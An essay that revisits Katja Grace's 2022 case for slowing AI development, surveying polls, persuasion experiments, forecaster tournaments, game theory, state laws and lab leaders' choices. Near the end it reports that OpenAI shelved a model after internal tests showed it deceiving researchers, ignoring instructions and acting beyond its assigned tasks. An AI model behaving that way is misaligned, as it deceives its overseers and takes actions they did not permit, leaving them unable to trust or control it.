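People ranked AI very low as an extinction risk in 2023 when they had to compare it with other dangers. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, which also ranked below an asteroid and a pandemic. In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI.

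General worry has probably grown since then. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. But people can tell pollsters they are worried and still be fairly relaxed about their own future. In an Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 19% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, and 38% expected it to affect them only a little or not at all (YouGov, 2026).

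A pollster in the LessWrong discussion warned that people tend to make up opinions on the spot about subjects they rarely think about. But when Annenberg interviewed the same people repeatedly about AI's effect on the country, their answers in the first and second rounds had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second and 1 would mean it predicted it perfectly. People answering at random would not be that consistent. Opinions on extinction may well be less firmly held, since fewer people have had reason to form one.

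People could answer all of these questions without choosing between AI and the cost of living, as voters must. Politicians may also have trouble turning the concern into votes, because 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trust either party. So Grace's remark that people don't seem to consider AI the most pressing problem still looks correct, even though many more of them now want it slowed.

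### What happens when someone makes the case

Most polls measure existing opinions, while Grace's heading is about convincing people. In an early experiment on persuasion in 2018, Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, then asked about American investment in military AI and cooperation with China. The message had no detectable effect on these policy preferences, though a message about the risks of an arms race with China slightly reduced support for military investment. The experiment is a poor test of Grace's claim, because someone could be convinced that AI is dangerous and still want their own country's army to have it. It does show that the argument for existential risk doesn't automatically lead people to support a particular policy.

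Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on beliefs more directly in a 2025 paper in PNAS. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This supports Grace, since reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure to the argument than a conversation with her. But the experiments measured opinion shortly after people read the headlines, and the added concern may fade within a week.

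People's reasons for rejecting the argument are also informative. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The same pollsters then put the statement to a new sample, of whom 31% disagreed, and sorted the objectors' explanations:

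| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The table is a problem for Grace's prediction that people would worry more once they learned that nobody programs modern AI systems in the ordinary way. Some of the objectors believed that an AI can only do what its programmers tell it, but they were part of a group trusting in human control that made up just 9% of the 31% who disagreed, or about 3% of everyone asked. Correcting the mistake might deepen the worry of people who already agree, but it would remove few objections. Far more people needed a reason to put AI ahead of climate change or war. However, the statement invites that objection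 by naming two rival dangers, and people don't always know why they hold an opinion.

### Forecasters who would not move

The most thorough attempt at persuasion was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 and wrote up in 2023. The participants were 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, rather than members of the general public. They spent months forecasting threats to humanity and arguing about them in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. The two groups' forecasts about AI were still far apart at the end.

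A follow-up in 2023 brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither side had moved much towards the other. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, such as extinction or a major fall in population. So the sceptics found it plausible that AI could go very badly, and disagreed with the worried group mainly about how soon and how completely.

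This partly fits Grace's guess that people who can't be persuaded are concentrated in intellectual circles near the AI risk community. The sceptics were well-informed people who had heard the arguments at length. Grace's explanation, intellectual status, fits less well, because superforecasters earn their reputation by being accurate and had little to gain from winning an argument on Twitter. The worried experts were also just as hard to persuade. Perhaps anyone who has thought about the question for long becomes hard to persuade, in which case the public is easier to persuade mainly because most people haven't settled on an answer.

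Some older evidence suggests that people with less education start out warier of AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high school education. They suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate are less enthusiastic, which seems a likelier explanation than Grace's idea about intellectual status.

### Attempts at an accessible case

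Grace had claimed that she could write a broadly compelling and accessible case for AI risk. In August 2024 she and Nathan Young published "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk", which briefly summarizes each argument. One is that AI systems may be competent agents with goals that conflict with ours. Another is an analogy between humanity's position and that of other primates once humans had become more intelligent than they were. Others are based on the speed of AI systems, competition between them, or the concern of many experts. Readers can look for the argument they consider strongest, and can finish the whole piece in far less than two hours. But it is closer to a reference list than to the single compelling story she seemed to have in mind in 2022.

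Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, tried the single story in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, written for general readers, became a New York Times bestseller, so a blunt version of the argument clearly had an audience. Its effect on opinion is hard to see in the polls. Pew found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, three months before the book came out, and 52% were a year later. Belief in existential risk could have risen without changing that number, and the higher figure in Quinnipiac's poll suggests that it did. But by then Americans had also heard warnings about rogue AI agents and calls for a slowdown from leaders of AI companies, which probably reached many more people than any book.

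## Whether agreement leads to slower AI development

People can accept that AI is dangerous and want it slowed without anything changing, because governments and companies make the decisions and have other priorities. One commenter raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of Grace's essay. If scientists and policymakers really thought a catastrophe likely, the commenter argued, governments would be spending tens of billions of dollars on research into how AI systems work inside, much as they subsidise chip factories, and top AI researchers would be applying for safety jobs in huge numbers. Neither was happening in 2022, so the commenter concluded that most of these people found the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains from advancing AI quickly.

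The commenter thought public worry about AI was unlikely to change this, because it seemed weaker than worry about climate change and nuclear war, and countries still produce fossil fuels and keep nuclear arsenals. If officials and their advisers think a public fear is confused, they will put economic growth and national security first. Some also fear a rival more than AI. A person who thinks a permanent Chinese dictatorship is more likely than an AI takeover can accept Grace's whole argument about the danger and still want America to build faster.

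Another commenter replied that nobody knew what politicians or voters wanted from AI, and that opinion was changing too fast for past inaction to be much of a guide. That reply holds up well for voters, who have since become much keener on slowing AI, but less clearly for governments. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should watch whether governments would prioritise the problem when it conflicted with other goals. He gave Covid-19 as a discouraging example, because he thought the world had continued to neglect the worst kinds of pandemic in spite of it.

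Partial agreement might be worse than none. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the same forum, argues that a government that knows little about advanced AI may slow its development because of ordinary worries, and one that understands it very well may act wisely. A government in between knows that AI could give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, and is tempted to race to build it. This is a serious problem for a persuasion campaign, because campaigners can't control which part of their message a defence ministry remembers.

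### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's best evidence that concern can restrain a valuable technology is that it has done so before. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early researchers in genetic engineering organised a moratorium on their own experiments, then agreed on guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Hardly any country pursues genetic modification of humans, although it could make a country more competitive and no treaty coordinates the restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

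Commenters used two of her other examples, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, to answer the comparison with climate change. Opposition to modified crops was probably weaker than today's concern about the climate, but it still slowed them. This is probably because governments could restrict modified crops at little immediate cost while they were new, whereas replacing fossil fuels is slow and expensive because the whole economy already runs on them. Nuclear power was partly established, and many countries kept their existing reactors but built few new ones.

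AI resembled genetically modified crops more in 2022 than it does now, because many people now use it every day and companies have built businesses on it. But a halt to training more capable systems would leave everyone with the AI they already have, much as countries that stopped building nuclear reactors kept their old ones. The immediate losers would be the developers and investors who are counting on the next model. There are far fewer of them than there are motorists, but they are rich and well organised.

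The comparison has other weaknesses. One commenter noted that countries restricted useful applications of nuclear technology while building thousands of weapons, and the equivalent for AI would be strict rules for consumer products and none for armies. The vaccine case also depended on a regulator that already had the power to forbid a trial. In most countries no agency has to approve the training of an AI model, so campaigners would first have to create such a regulator.

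Critics' favourite counterexample is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked Critch why governments would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they hadn't banned this research. Another commenter was baffled that governments were still paying for it just after a pandemic, when anyone could see the danger and it had no powerful defenders that the commenter knew of. The United States stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and started again in 2017.

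In reply, a third commenter pointed to the American export controls of October 2022, which denied China the chips used to train the most capable AI systems. The US government had done nothing as disruptive or costly about viruses. Grace also lists cutting the supply of computing power as a way to slow AI. However, the controls were meant to keep China behind, so they show that a government will restrain a rival's AI, which is a much smaller step than restraining its own.

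The evidence from the virus example has since become more mixed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which suggests that a government can eventually act on an obvious danger without a strong lobby pushing for action. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and AI developers can train several generations of models in that time.

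### Grace's game at 5%

Grace thinks people assume an arms race too quickly, and uses a small game to show why. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. She then adds a probability, p, that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units.

A player who builds alone therefore loses 1 for building, then gains 10 if the world survives or loses another 10 if it doesn't, for an average of 9 − 20p. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, and each expects −1 − 10p. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether or not the world survives, either to the disaster or to the rival.

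| First player's choice | Other player abstains | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace works through the case of p = 0.5. If the other player abstains, building yields −1 and abstaining yields 0. If the other player builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10. Each player should therefore copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both abstain without a binding treaty.

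Grace doesn't work through p = 0.05, the median from her survey, so the following calculation is not hers. At 5%, building alone yields 8 and building against another builder yields −1.5. Building is better whatever the other player does, unless p rises above 0.45. If the game were realistic, a typical AI researcher who believed the survey's median answer would do better by racing.

But Grace calls her parameters made up, and the result depends heavily on how bad doom is assumed to be. She counts it as a loss of ten units, the same as losing to the rival. If doom is instead a loss of D units, building alone with a 5% chance of doom yields 8.5 − 0.05D, which is negative when D is above 170. So a player who thinks extinction is more than 17 times as bad as losing should abstain, provided the other player abstains too. Many people would probably say extinction is at least that much worse.

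The proviso is harder to meet. If the other player builds, building too is still better by 8.5 units, however high D is, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. If a second builder instead raised the risk from 5% to 10%, abstaining would be best whatever the other player did, as long as D was above 170. But someone who runs an AI lab may well believe that having a careful lab in the lead makes everyone safer.

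Grace also has a more elaborate model in which slowing down is best even though unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the opponent is racing as fast as it can. If you put all your effort into safety, you certainly lose the race, but the opponent gets half of the benefit of your safety work, and its fairly safe victory is worth more to you than your own unsafe one. The result depends on the opponent using your safety work, which Grace grants is uncertain.

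In practice, nobody knows p, or at what level of capability the race would become suicidal. One commenter pointed out that each developer has an incentive to go right up to its own estimate of that level, and with enough developers, one will overestimate it. Good information would help, as Grace hopes, but it would have to be precise enough to identify that level, and a general belief that AI is risky isn't.

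### How a successful campaign could go wrong

Even a campaign that changed policy might not make anyone safer. Rohin Shah worried that limits would constrain the cautious companies most. He also expected a slowdown to create an overhang, a stock of cheaper chips and better methods that developers could use all at once when the restrictions ended. AI might then advance suddenly, leaving less time to notice problems. Another commenter guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring human-level AI slightly sooner, by pushing researchers to invent better algorithms instead of making models bigger.

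Other critics wanted to slow AI later. One thought an extra year with quite advanced AI might be ten times as useful to safety researchers as an extra year in 2022, because they could test their ideas on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Support for slowing down should also be easier to win after clear demonstrations of harm. Grace lists a version of this argument and says it could go either way. Her argument for gaining time early is that opinion and geopolitics can shift a lot in a year, as views of the coronavirus did in February 2020, so one year of delay may lead to more.

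The value of late time seems real, but I would be wary of the idea that restraint gets easier.

Slowing AI development also gets harder as more people and businesses come to depend on AI, and people can abandon limits they agreed on in advance once a system reaches them. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, his 2023 response to the pause letter. He thinks that fifty years earlier, most people aware of the issue would have wanted a hard stop once an AI spoke fluently, said it was self-aware and demanded human rights. Developers went past that point. Yudkowsky thought they were probably right to, since the systems were probably imitating their training data, but there will usually be a reason like this to continue.

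The LessWrong reviewer who complained that the popular arguments were about jobs and copyright still thought it was probably right to work with people who hold them. But the reviewer feared that it is hard to stay in an alliance without confusing your own beliefs with your allies'. Grace's answer to worries of this kind is that "obstruction doesn't need discernment". She argues that there are many more ways to break something than to make it work, so even ignorant regulations slow things down, usually by accident.

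People who block a data center because of its noise or electricity use still reduce the computing power available. But movements tend to win what they ask for, which may not be slower AI development. The commenter who doubted policymakers' interest pointed out that privacy campaigners never tried to ban computers, and expected people who think AI takeover is nonsense to demand privacy rules, not limits on the size of models. Another reader saw a tension with Grace's claim elsewhere in the essay that opposing dangerous AI means choosing between good and bad technologies and has nothing to do with Luddism. People who oppose AI indiscriminately aren't making that choice, and may hold back medical AI as much as anything dangerous.

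### Letters, briefings and laws

The first big test was the pause letter of March 2023, three months after Grace's essay. No leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he said this to correct the letter rather than as a concession to it. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his AI company, xAI. The letter made it more respectable to talk about slowing AI, but there is little sign that it slowed AI development.

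People who brief legislators report a warmer reception than pessimists expected. Akash Wasil, who held dozens of meetings with American congressional staff in the spring and summer of 2023, wrote on LessWrong that most of them knew little about AI and were open to hearing about its worst risks. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI had briefed more than 70 members of parliament and peers by May 2025. By that December, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. These are campaigners' accounts of their own work, and politicians are often agreeable to visitors, but a public endorsement is stronger evidence of support than a polite meeting. The British government had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto but still hadn't introduced a bill when the hundredth parliamentarian signed.

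Some American states went further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It replaced a stronger bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. That bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

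A reader of Grace's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether AI companies would lobby against a slowdown as fossil fuel companies had. Some of them did. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

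Neither state law limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can develop it. The laws may shift a little effort towards safety, which Grace would count as slowing AI, and they give regulators information they would need for a stricter law. They seem unlikely to have delayed any model by more than the time it takes to write the reports.

### What the lab leaders did

Events soon came close to testing Grace's guess about the ten lab leaders. In May 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. All three companies then built much more capable models. Either the leaders believed less than they had signed, or their belief wasn't enough to make them slow down. The second seems more likely, since each leader could still think that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone else. *We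 Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, concludes that there is "no mechanism" for slowing down "except government".

But a company can hold back a particular model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model was due in October and was meant to handle more complex tasks without human help, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In internal tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, also notes that OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models in September.

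OpenAI gave something up by this, and the restraint was real, but it is unclear whether it slowed development. OpenAI had already trained the model and could go on learning from it. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), so customers didn't wait long. But OpenAI wrote that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

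Miles Brundage, who then led policy research at OpenAI, had anticipated the problem. In a comment on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the essay, he objected to Grace's broad definition of slowing AI. On his narrower definition, a cancelled launch counts only if it makes capabilities improve more slowly. Someone suggested that fewer releases would mean less money and therefore slower progress. The reply was that progress had depended only loosely on selling the most powerful systems, partly because demand from video games had helped make chips cheaper, but that this could change. Now that AI companies sell their best models to pay for the next ones, repeated delays might well slow development, though a single cancelled launch probably doesn't.

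Lab leaders have also begun to discuss limits on development itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. This resembles the conditional halt in Grace's definition of slowing AI. The proposal is striking coming from Brockman, who had helped fund the campaign against stricter laws a year earlier. The limits would bind the leading companies first, though a sceptic could say that a leading company gains from limits that stop others from catching up.

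The proposal needs a way to measure how capable a model is, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. The two companies are now debating how to measure a limit, but they haven't agreed on one, so the exchange hasn't yet slowed development.
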